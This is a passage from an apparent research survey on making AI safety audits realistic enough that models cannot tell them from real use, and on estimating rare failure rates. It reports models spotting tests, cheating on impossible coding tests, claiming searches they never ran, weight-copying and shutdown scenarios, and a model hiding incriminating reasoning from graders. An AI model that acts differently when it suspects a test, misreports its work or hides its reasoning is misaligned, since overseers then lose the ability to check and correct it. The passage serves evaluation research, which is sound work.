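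Measuring whether the extra realism worked was expensive too. For the experiments reported in the paper, producing the audits cost about $101,000 and calculating the win rates cost about $92,000. Earlier trials that the paper leaves out cost at least another $32,000.

The gains don't seem to come from fitting one model's preferences. In coding audits, the team had GPT-5.5 judge the Opus 4.8 transcripts and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5, and refinement still raised the win rates. It also lowered verbalised awareness, though GPT-5.5 almost never mentioned a test to begin with. When asked, however, GPT-5.5 picked out the audit 99% of the time. OpenAI exposes less of its models' reasoning, which may partly explain why GPT-5.5 so rarely mentioned a test, but a tester relying on verbalised awareness alone would have thought it the easiest of the four models to fool.

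Most of the improvement came from repeated criticism. On Sonnet 4.6, refining a single draft 16 times raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrefined drafts barely raised it. A critique identifies a particular flaw that the next draft can remove, whereas a fresh draft may well contain the same flaw.

### Spending the same money on longer audits

A tester with $20 or $30 per audit could instead buy more attempts. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this by restoring rollbacks and giving the auditor 235 turns, which it typically spread over five to nine branches. At the corrected prices, these long audits cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as refined ones.

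The team then picked the most realistic branch of each audit. To avoid rewarding lucky branches, they chose it with one set of deployment transcripts and scored it with another. On Sonnet 4.6, these branches had a win rate of 18%, against 28% for refined audits and 9% for plain ones on the same comparisons. On Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they were no more realistic than plain audits, within the margin of error. The branches were also three to five times as long as plain audits, which may have made them easier to recognize as tests.

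Longer audits were better at provoking bad behaviour. The worst branch of each longer audit was more concerning on average than the refined audit for all three targets, although on Sonnet 4.6 the advantage almost disappeared once the team excluded branches that no longer followed the seed instruction. Ahlqvist and colleagues conclude that adding turns is better for current models, which rarely appear to game evaluations, and that refinement is better for a tester who worries that a model does. This advice is hard to apply because the tester would have to know beforehand whether the model games its tests.

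### When realism changes the test

An auditor can make a test look real by no longer testing anything, so the judge also scored seed adherence, meaning how faithfully the auditor carried out its instruction, from 0 to 1. Refinement lowered adherence for every target. The drop was modest for three of them, but for GPT-5.5 adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

To find out why adherence fell, the team put Opus 4.8 into each of GPT-5.5's three roles in turn. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 mentioned the specific aim of the test in about 9% of its critiques and Opus 4.8 in 49%, so GPT-5.5's advice more often led the auditor away from that aim. This drift doesn't explain all of the gain in realism, because win rates also rose on the seed instructions where adherence held up.

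Even a faithful refined audit differs from the plain one in more than realism. In one scenario, the target was the shopping assistant for a dark-web drug market. The plain version stated this in the system prompt and opened with a bare request for MDMA, which every target refused. In the refined version, the system prompt read like ordinary shop software, and the user wrote like a customer who had recently lost money to a scammer. Sonnet 4.6 searched the market and returned a ranked list of sellers, but objected to its own answer a turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

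In another scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station and had one tool that could alert the regulator. In the plain audit, it found falsified figures and sent an alert, then later disobeyed an order to stand down and sent a second alert. In the refined audit, emissions stayed within the permit, nobody ordered it to stand down, and it could contact the plant manager. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised channel and left the decision to management.

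Across the full set, concerning behaviour rose on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell on GPT-5.5. A disguised request is harder to refuse than a blunt one, whether or not the model suspects a test, so the rise doesn't show that the models had been hiding misbehaviour from testers. Separating the effect of disguise from the effect of suspecting a test would require audits that word requests identically and vary only how real the surroundings look.

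The same difficulty affects a result from Gram, a framework similar to Petri that Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar built to audit Google's Gemini agents. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' summary, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. If the agents had been behaving well only because they recognised the tests, more realism should have increased sabotage. The fall is therefore some evidence against that worry, and suggests that artificial pressure caused much of the earlier sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* also found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. But fewer nudges alone could have lowered the rate in Gram, and an agent that still recognised the more realistic test would also have behaved well.

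### Putting the target in its real software

Coding agents normally run inside a harness, a program that supplies the model's system prompt, defines its tools and inserts reminders while the model works. An auditor that makes up these parts can easily get them wrong. Ahlqvist and colleagues' second method, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), instead runs the target inside the real harness: Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. DISH intercepts the messages between harness and model, so the auditor still controls what the target sees. Unlike refinement, it needs no extra drafts or critiques, so it probably adds much less to the cost of each audit.

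The team tried DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6, from 0.1% to 3% on GPT-5.5, from 1% to 3% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 3% on Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 2% on Opus 4.7. Only the increases on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining DISH with four rounds of refinement gave the highest win rate on every target, though it reached only 9% on GPT-5.5. Verbalised awareness stayed about the same with DISH alone.

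Most of these scenarios were dramatic, such as a chance for the model to copy its own weights to an outside server, and might look like tests in any surroundings. To remove that clue, the team took the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each simulation with the original session, so that both were ordinary programming work on the same task. Even so, neither method alone raised the win rate on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, and combining them didn't reliably help. Much of what reveals an audit is therefore in the simulated surroundings, such as invented tool results, and a tester can't fix that by choosing more ordinary tasks.

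The ordinary tasks also revealed a weakness in the win rate. On Opus 4.7, averaged over several choices of auditor and wording, DISH had a slightly lower win rate against the real sessions (13.6%) than plain Petri did (15.8%). But when the model compared DISH with plain Petri directly, it chose DISH 59.2% of the time. Realism doesn't behave like a single quantity here, so a method that improves one comparison may not improve another.

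### Using people to set a bound

Red-teamers, people who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, could show how much of the gap comes from simulation. Developers already use them. For example, *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), on the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, lists human and automated red teaming among its safety evaluations. Red-teaming usually aims to find harmful behaviour, though, so bounding awareness would require a further comparison. People would write the user's messages, the target would work with real tools in an isolated machine, and the target would then rank these transcripts against transcripts from deployment. A win rate near 50% would mean that the simulator causes Petri's low rates. If the rate stayed near Petri's, the requests themselves would be revealing the test, and a better simulator would help little.

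Human writers might reduce targets' awareness of being tested less than one would expect. While developing their method, Ahlqvist and colleagues never saw a target remark that the user seemed to be an AI. Human time is also expensive. A two-hour conversation by a red-teamer earning $50 an hour would cost $100, three to five times as much as most of the refined audits in the table.

One team member checked the lower bound by rating 65 transcripts in which an AI judge had flagged possible awareness, nearly always without knowing which model or method had produced them. The judges' scores tracked these ratings fairly well but were slightly too low. The human ratings also showed less stated awareness in refined audits for every target. Because the rater saw only flagged transcripts, this check could not reveal awareness that all the judges had missed.

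### Does realism cost more for more capable models?

The clearest evidence comes from an earlier version of critique refinement, which the team ran on three Anthropic models of increasing capability. With plain Petri, the win rate was 66% on Haiku 4.5, 12% on Sonnet 4.6 and 3% on Opus 4.7. Haiku 4.5 rated the audits as more convincing than real conversations. Eleven rounds of refinement raised the rates to 83%, 35% and 11%. With refinement, which used 35 model calls per turn, audits of Opus 4.7 were about as convincing as audits of Sonnet 4.6 with plain Petri, which used two.

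The costs in the table follow the same pattern. A refined audit of Opus 4.8 costs 36 times as much as a plain audit of Sonnet 4.6 and has a lower win rate, 7% against 10%. Part of the cost difference is that each call to Opus 4.8 costs more. Price per call also tends to rise with capability, and this makes audits of more capable targets more expensive because the target has to serve as its own critic.

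It is less clear that each improvement is harder to achieve. Refinement raised the win rate, which is how often the model ranks the audit as more realistic, by 16 percentage points on Sonnet 4.6 and 5 on GPT-5.5. But the odds of a win rose more on GPT-5.5, about sixfold compared with threefold on Sonnet 4.6. With starting rates as low as 1%, rounding alone can change these ratios a good deal. The more capable models do start from a much lower win rate, so a tester has further to go to reach any given level.

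Better auditors might make up for this, since the simulator can improve along with the target. In one experiment, the team varied the auditor while using plain Petri to imitate ordinary coding sessions for Opus 4.7. The win rate was 15% with Sonnet 4.6 as auditor, 22% with Opus 4.7, 17% with the newer Opus 4.8 and 9% with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from only 100 comparisons, but together they are little evidence that a newer auditor is enough to close the gap.

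None of these experiments included Mythos 5.2 or any other model released since September 2026, so extending the trend to the newest models is a guess. The 40 deployment transcripts used for comparison are also a narrow sample. Half came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that the target models may have seen in training, and half came from a few research fellows. The ChatGPT replies might also stand out because of their style, since Li and colleagues found that style affects how test-like a transcript seems.

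A win rate also doesn't measure how certain the model is. Sonnet 4.6's 26% could mean that it was somewhat unsure about every pair, or that it was certain, and right, about 48% of the pairs and guessed on the other 52%. The second case would be much more useful to a model that waits until it is sure before misbehaving, and the refined audits would then have helped the tester less than the average suggests.

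## Can records of real use replace built environments?

A company whose agents already do real work has thousands of repositories, complaints and invoices on file. A tester with access to those records can replay a session up to some point and let a new model continue it. The model reads text that real people and software produced, and the tester has to simulate only what happens after the model starts to act.

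The argument from cost is therefore weaker for whoever holds the records. A model might be triggered by evidence of real use that is too expensive to fake, such as years of consistent project history. If the developer regularly replays sessions with such histories, the same evidence also appears in tests and no longer distinguishes real use from testing.

### How a replay works

OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the team picks user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, so common requests appear more often than rare ones. The team uses only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, anything with a file attached. Software then removes account identifiers and other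 identifying details.

For each chosen message, the team keeps the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discards the rest. The candidate model writes the next reply. A grader model checks the reply for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate its forecasts were.

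Suppose a user once asked an older model how to free up space on a server. The candidate would receive the question and everything before it, and a grader could check whether the candidate advised deleting the backups. The user's next message is useless because it replies to the older model's answer. The team tried simulating several further turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

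OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. To measure evaluation awareness, the team showed GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked whether each was a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations the figure was at least 98.9%, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

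GPT-5.2 also rarely brought up testing unprompted. A monitor found explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. The simulated rates for both measures, and for a third covering any reasoning about oversight, were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates.

These results are much better than those for simulated audits, but the comparison was easy in one respect, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. Before a release, the candidate has to continue an older model's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style. Li and colleagues' finding that a transcript's author affects how test-like it seems supports this concern.

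### How good the forecasts were

A replay is useful only if the model behaves in it as it will after release. OpenAI compared replays with its existing set of difficult prompts, real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

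Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. In 11 of 20 categories, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, but on average they were no better. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

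To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The prefixes were then exactly right, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the replay software. Errors from that software accounted for most of the largest misses. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the replies and the software that serves users, and has since fixed that mismatch.

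A developer with good records therefore still has to pay for realism, but the money goes into making the test environment match its own software rather than inventing facts. Nubank, a digital bank that screens its customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them, had a similar experience. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that most of the engineering effort went into integration. After that work was done, a batch of 100 simulated sessions took less than ten minutes.

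### When the agent uses tools

Recorded chats are easier to replay than agent sessions because the conversation so far contains nearly everything the model needs. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in a session, and the results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Restoring all of them to their earlier state is often impractical, and connecting an untested model to the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

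OpenAI therefore has another model make up the tool results, as in a Petri audit, but gives it much more to work from:

- the original session, so that a repeated command can return the recorded result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which harmless commands can actually run;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The team tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the real and the simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulation used no aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in simulated replays of its own sessions as it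 had in the real ones.

The 49.5% figure probably overstates how well the method would fool a new model, because the judge was the predecessor of the model under test, GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead had each target model judge its own audits. OpenAI also used only sessions for which it had the complete state of the code, which many companies don't store.

The recorded results help least when the new model acts differently from the old one. In the backup example, the simulator can copy the file listings from the record, but if the older model never called `volumeDelete`, the simulator has to invent the reply to that call, at the moment the tester cares about most. The invented reply matters little if the tester only wants to know whether the agent would attempt the deletion, because the agent has already made its choice. It matters more if the tester also wants to know what the agent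 does next, such as whether it admits the mistake.

Realistic results don't remove all suspicion either. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models start to wonder whether they are being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens in real sessions too. A simulator that left out such events would arouse less suspicion than real work does, but it would also be less realistic. OpenAI's simulator can copy these events from the original session, which is useful because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.

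Nubank avoids the problem by having any tool that would change something return a made-up reply in the right format. As a result, the screening doesn't test side effects or anything that should persist between calls. It can catch an agent that calls tools incorrectly, but it would reveal little about lost backups.

OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Graders often need that reasoning to recognise deception, so some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour they no longer detect.

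### Keeping only part of the record

Replaying a uniform sample of recorded use mostly reproduces ordinary work. To test for a particular danger, a tester has to add to the records or use parts of them and build the rest of the environment.

LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa (2026), adds the least to the real record. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues' summary, it replays real agent sessions with a test prompt added at the end, and comes close to the realism of genuine user conversations. For the backup test, the tester might take a long session of real server maintenance and add a final request to free up disk space, which would mean writing one message instead of a whole repository. The message would still have to follow naturally from the session, and a simulator would again be needed to produce the results of anything the agent did next.

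Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, reused the materials of real sessions but not the conversations. They gave Petri's auditor a folder of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug without changing its test, which was impossible to pass. Over 50 audits, each compared with 25 of Kissane's coding sessions, the folder raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

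The model cheated on the impossible tests about as often as before. Either its suspicions had little effect on this behaviour, or a win rate of 32.8% was still too low to change it. Kissane and colleagues raise the second possibility, since a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain. The folder also takes work to maintain. When it held less relevant code, realism fell slightly, and the auditor was more likely to ignore it and invent a codebase.

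For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute collected logs of their own work with Claude Code and had a language model summarise each session as a task. An auditor then acted out the tasks from scratch in a close imitation of Claude Code, which the team had built by intercepting the program's messages to Anthropic. When shown a real session and a simulated one, most of the models tested did worse than chance at identifying the simulation. A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did best, identifying it 62% of the time.

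That success may not have lasted, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 usually spotted the sessions that Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because comparing a simulation with the original session for the same task makes differences easier to spot. But the newer models may also be better at recognising invented tool results, and a replay that keeps the real results contains fewer signs of simulation for them to detect.

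### Who can afford it

OpenAI says that conventional evaluations take significantly more manual effort than deployment simulation, which has a one-time infrastructure cost and then reuses conversations and graders. With simulation, a developer covers more situations by buying more computing time instead of hiring more people. At *TheAgentCompany*'s 17 hours per task, building 54,000 tasks by hand would take about 920,000 hours, or 460 person-years. This comparison overstates the advantage of using records, because a hand-built task comes with its own check for success and many recorded tasks probably resemble one another. Even so, the difference is large enough to change which tests are practical for a developer.

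An outside evaluator doesn't get this saving, because users' conversations are private and developers usually can't share them. Even small donated collections are hard to share. Ahlqvist and colleagues published most of their materials but had to withhold the coding sessions that research fellows had donated for internal use only.

Outsiders can use public records instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5-series models, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. This loss of accuracy is small given that WildChat is free and two or three years out of date.

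The loss is much larger for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as misreporting what the model has completed, were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of long sessions with tools, which developers could check against their private data.

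The AI Security Institute's solution was to record its own staff, and any organisation that uses coding agents could do the same. Such records are real and cost little, but they cover only the organisation's own work. An evaluator can't learn from a government institute's logs how a model behaves inside an AI company or a bank. To find out, the evaluator must either build the environment, at the costs described earlier, or rely on the developer's own simulation and trust its sampling and graders. Publishing forecasts before release helps somewhat, but the traffic needed to check them is also private.

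### Situations nobody has recorded

Records contain what people asked of earlier models. OpenAI found that the age of its conversations caused only modest errors, but all the models in that study belonged to one series and did similar work. If a new model can run a project alone for a week, people will give it jobs that no earlier model received, so there will be no prefixes from those jobs to replay.

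Records of real use also miss rare events. OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Real opportunities for a strategic model to do serious harm may well be rarer than that, so the records may contain none. Testers could deliberately pick riskier conversations and correct the estimates afterwards, but this works only if the records contain conversations similar enough to such an opportunity.

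For such cases the tester has to invent the situation, and real materials then help much less. Kissane and colleagues also ran a scenario in which the model learned that it was about to be shut down and could try to prevent it. With the folder of real materials alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the folder to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%. Similarly, the AI Security Institute's imitation of Claude Code was convincing for ordinary tasks, but when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could tell the sessions from real ones, often pointing to the high stakes. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test in 12.7% of these sabotage scenarios, or 17.1% when it reasoned first. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%, or 36.3% when it reasoned first.

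Some of this suspicion would also arise in real use. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations, it consistently ranked harmful WildChat requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A real emergency might look like a test to the model. That would make an invented emergency more representative than its win rate suggests, but checking this would require records of how models behave in real emergencies.

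## How many runs would a perfect test environment need?

Suppose a tester solved all of these problems, so that the model couldn't tell the test from deployment, the test situations were drawn at random from those it will meet in real use, and the runs were independent. Each run would then show what the model would have done for a real customer. Testing would still be expensive, because a sufficiently rare failure probably won't appear unless the tester does many runs.

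### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent deletes a backup in one run. The probability of n independent runs without a deletion is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the tester wants to know how large p could still be. The largest p that gives n clean runs at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

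Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred runs of the backup test without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The rule also qualifies Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example. After a million miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the vehicle fails less than once in about 330,000 miles, but only 63% confident that it fails less than once in a million miles.

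Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million clean runs. If one of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester has to reach 4.7 million runs without a second failure. To pass reliably, the agent must have a true failure rate well below one in a million. At exactly that rate, it would have only a 5% chance of completing three million clean runs. For a 95% chance, it could fail no more than about once in 58 million runs.

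### What the runs cost

Ahlqvist and colleagues' simulated audits cost $0.93 each in the cheapest version for Sonnet 4.6 and $33.80 each in the refined version for Opus 4.8. Neither version is close to a perfect environment, so an audit in a perfect one would probably cost more.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs | At $0.93 per run | At $33.80 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $2,800 | $101,000 |
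| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $279,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $2.8 million | $101 million |
| 1 in 17.5 billion | 52.5 billion | $49 billion | $1.8 trillion |

The last row corresponds to a week of ChatGPT use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day, or 17.5 billion a week. A failure in one message per million would happen about 17,500 times a week. To show that the expected number of failures is below one a week, a tester would need 52.5 billion clean runs, equal to three weeks of the service's traffic. For any service, the test has to be three times as large as the period of use it covers.

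A chat message is much cheaper to simulate than an agent's session, and most messages give the model no opportunity to do serious harm. At a tenth of a cent per message, a price chosen only for illustration, 52.5 billion runs would cost $52.5 million. A large developer could afford that once, but it would have to repeat the test for each of the several models it releases a year.

A person or an automated judge also has to notice the failures. If an automated judge misses half of them, the tester needs twice as many runs. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 runs, people have to check 300 false alarms after three million runs.

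A failure is harder to notice when the tester doesn't know what kind to look for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's team calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for an audit of about 700,000 items of real GPT-5.4 traffic to find it. They assumed it would take ten examples to recognise a new kind, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. The threshold was 0.00286%, almost seven times what the rule of three gives for the same sample. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a kind of misbehaviour just below that threshold would occur about 500,000 times a week.

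### Earlier results for aircraft and cars

Engineers reached the same conclusion about ordinary software decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same expression, (1 − p)ⁿ. They consider a flight computer that may fail with probability at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. They calculate that testers would have to wait for three failures, or 342 years with 10,000 copies, to reliably distinguish this computer from one that fails ten times as often.

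Butler and Finelli also considered estimating reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to fix 23 bugs before the software was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Their result depends partly on the price of copies. They note that testers of such fault-tolerant systems could rarely afford more than ten. An AI developer can run many thousands of copies of a model at once, and a million copies would complete the 10 billion hours of testing in about 14 months. The main obstacle for learned systems is therefore the cost of computing and judging, rather than time, as it was for flight computers.

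Self-driving cars are in between, because each test needs a vehicle and a road. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimate in *Driving to Safety* that test driving would take millions, if not billions, of miles, depending on the claim, and conclude that the industry needs other ways to demonstrate safety.

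### Aiming the runs at likely failures

A tester who knows where failures can happen needs far fewer runs. Suppose only one job in a thousand gives the agent any way to delete a backup. An overall failure rate of one in a million then means a rate of one in a thousand among those jobs. Three thousand clean runs of such jobs are enough to rule out a rate that high, and they cost about $101,000 even at the higher price. The saving depends on correctly estimating how many jobs give the agent an opportunity. If the true share is one in a hundred, perhaps because of a tool nobody thought of, the same runs only support an overall bound of one in 100,000.

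Importance sampling applies this idea when the tester knows only roughly where the failures are. The tester samples risky cases more often than they occur in use and gives each failure less weight to compensate. If the test includes a situation 1,000 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this method on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% by plain sampling would take some 10 million runs. But the failures clustered around particular values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b came when a certain fraction was 2/7. By learning which values caused failures and testing those more often, the team needed up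 to 156 times fewer runs for equally precise estimates. However, they left out combinations of model and problem in which they had seen too few failures, which are the cases where testers most need help.

Failures can also be rare because the model answers the same request differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most predictable answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To reduce the sampling needed, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted the results to estimate how often the original model would give such answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples,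 and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead change the model's weights by training a copy to produce the rare event more often. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the events they could check best, with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of them were within about a factor of 16 of the true value.

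Liu and colleagues pause the model while it is writing, make extra copies of the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drop some of the others. This method needs no second model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses internal activations, so far in networks of one to four layers.

Angell, Yang and Liu and their colleagues all estimate the failure rate for one fixed request, but that rate can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the open-weight model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million runs. For the worst paraphrase, the rate was 19%. Testers who ran a single staged repository millions of times would therefore learn little about the next one. The methods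 also require access to the model's internals or output probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models often don't have.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event using only the model's answers. They split the event into steps. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and so on, six steps give a probability of one in a million. Each step needs only a modest sample. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But the prompts come from a formula that turns random numbers into strings of words, so the results don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour. The method also needs a failure that comes in degrees, as length does,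 and it is less clear how to define degrees for a failure such as deleting a backup.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A tester can also extrapolate from failures that nearly happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assign each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be one in a thousand even if the tester has never seen the query cause a failure. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

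With the highest probability written as 10⁻ᵏ, the forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻³, the factor is 3/4, so k should be 2.25 for 10,000 queries, 1.69 for 100,000 and 1.27 for a million. The worst query in a million should therefore cause a failure about 5% of the time. In practice, the team fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. The assumption of a constant factor comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, and it holds for many distributions but not all.

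The team tested this with Anthropic's models, mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

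These forecasts took little compute because the team mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a model's owner can compute without sampling any answers. No single sentence corresponds to deleting a backup, so a tester would have to run each situation many times. Running 1,000 situations 500 times each would take 500,000 runs, a sixth of the three million that the rule of three requires. Importance sampling could reduce the number of runs needed. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas going from a million test runs to a week of ChatGPT is a 17,500-fold increase.

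Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to show a large error. They point out that the trend can change beyond the sample, and that deployment may contain a rare, more dangerous kind of input that the sample lacks.

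They propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced one small model's squared error by a factor of 3.3. The approach is promising for ordinary failures, but it can correct the forecast only for kinds of input that the developer has already collected.

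### When the condition never occurs in a test

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only over the situations from which the tester draws. Suppose the agent deletes backups only under a condition that holds in a share q of jobs, and does so with probability f when it holds. Its overall failure rate is q × f. If that condition never occurs in the test, every run will be clean, and adding runs will lower the calculated bound without changing the real failure rate.

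Even a test environment that copies present use perfectly can miss conditions that the model will meet after release. No sample drawn before release contains next year's date, a tool that a cloud provider has yet to introduce, or a kind of job that people will give only to the new model. The sample may also miss a condition that already exists but is rare. If the condition holds in one job in 10 million, a million runs have less than a 10% chance of including it.

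Once a tester has thought of the condition, checking it takes relatively few runs. If the agent deletes backups in at least a tenth of jobs after a certain date, the tester can set the clock past that date and will probably see a deletion within about 30 runs. Kim and colleagues could run every variant of each problem, about 100,000 in all, and so could discover that 2/7 caused trouble. But a trigger of 20 random letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 600 billion years.

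Cleverer sampling, such as importance sampling, helps only if something observable indicates where to look for the trigger. Schwarzer and Niekum note that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from the common inputs can succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no feasible number of queries will find.

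## Which properties of a neural network can be decided at all, and how hard is it?

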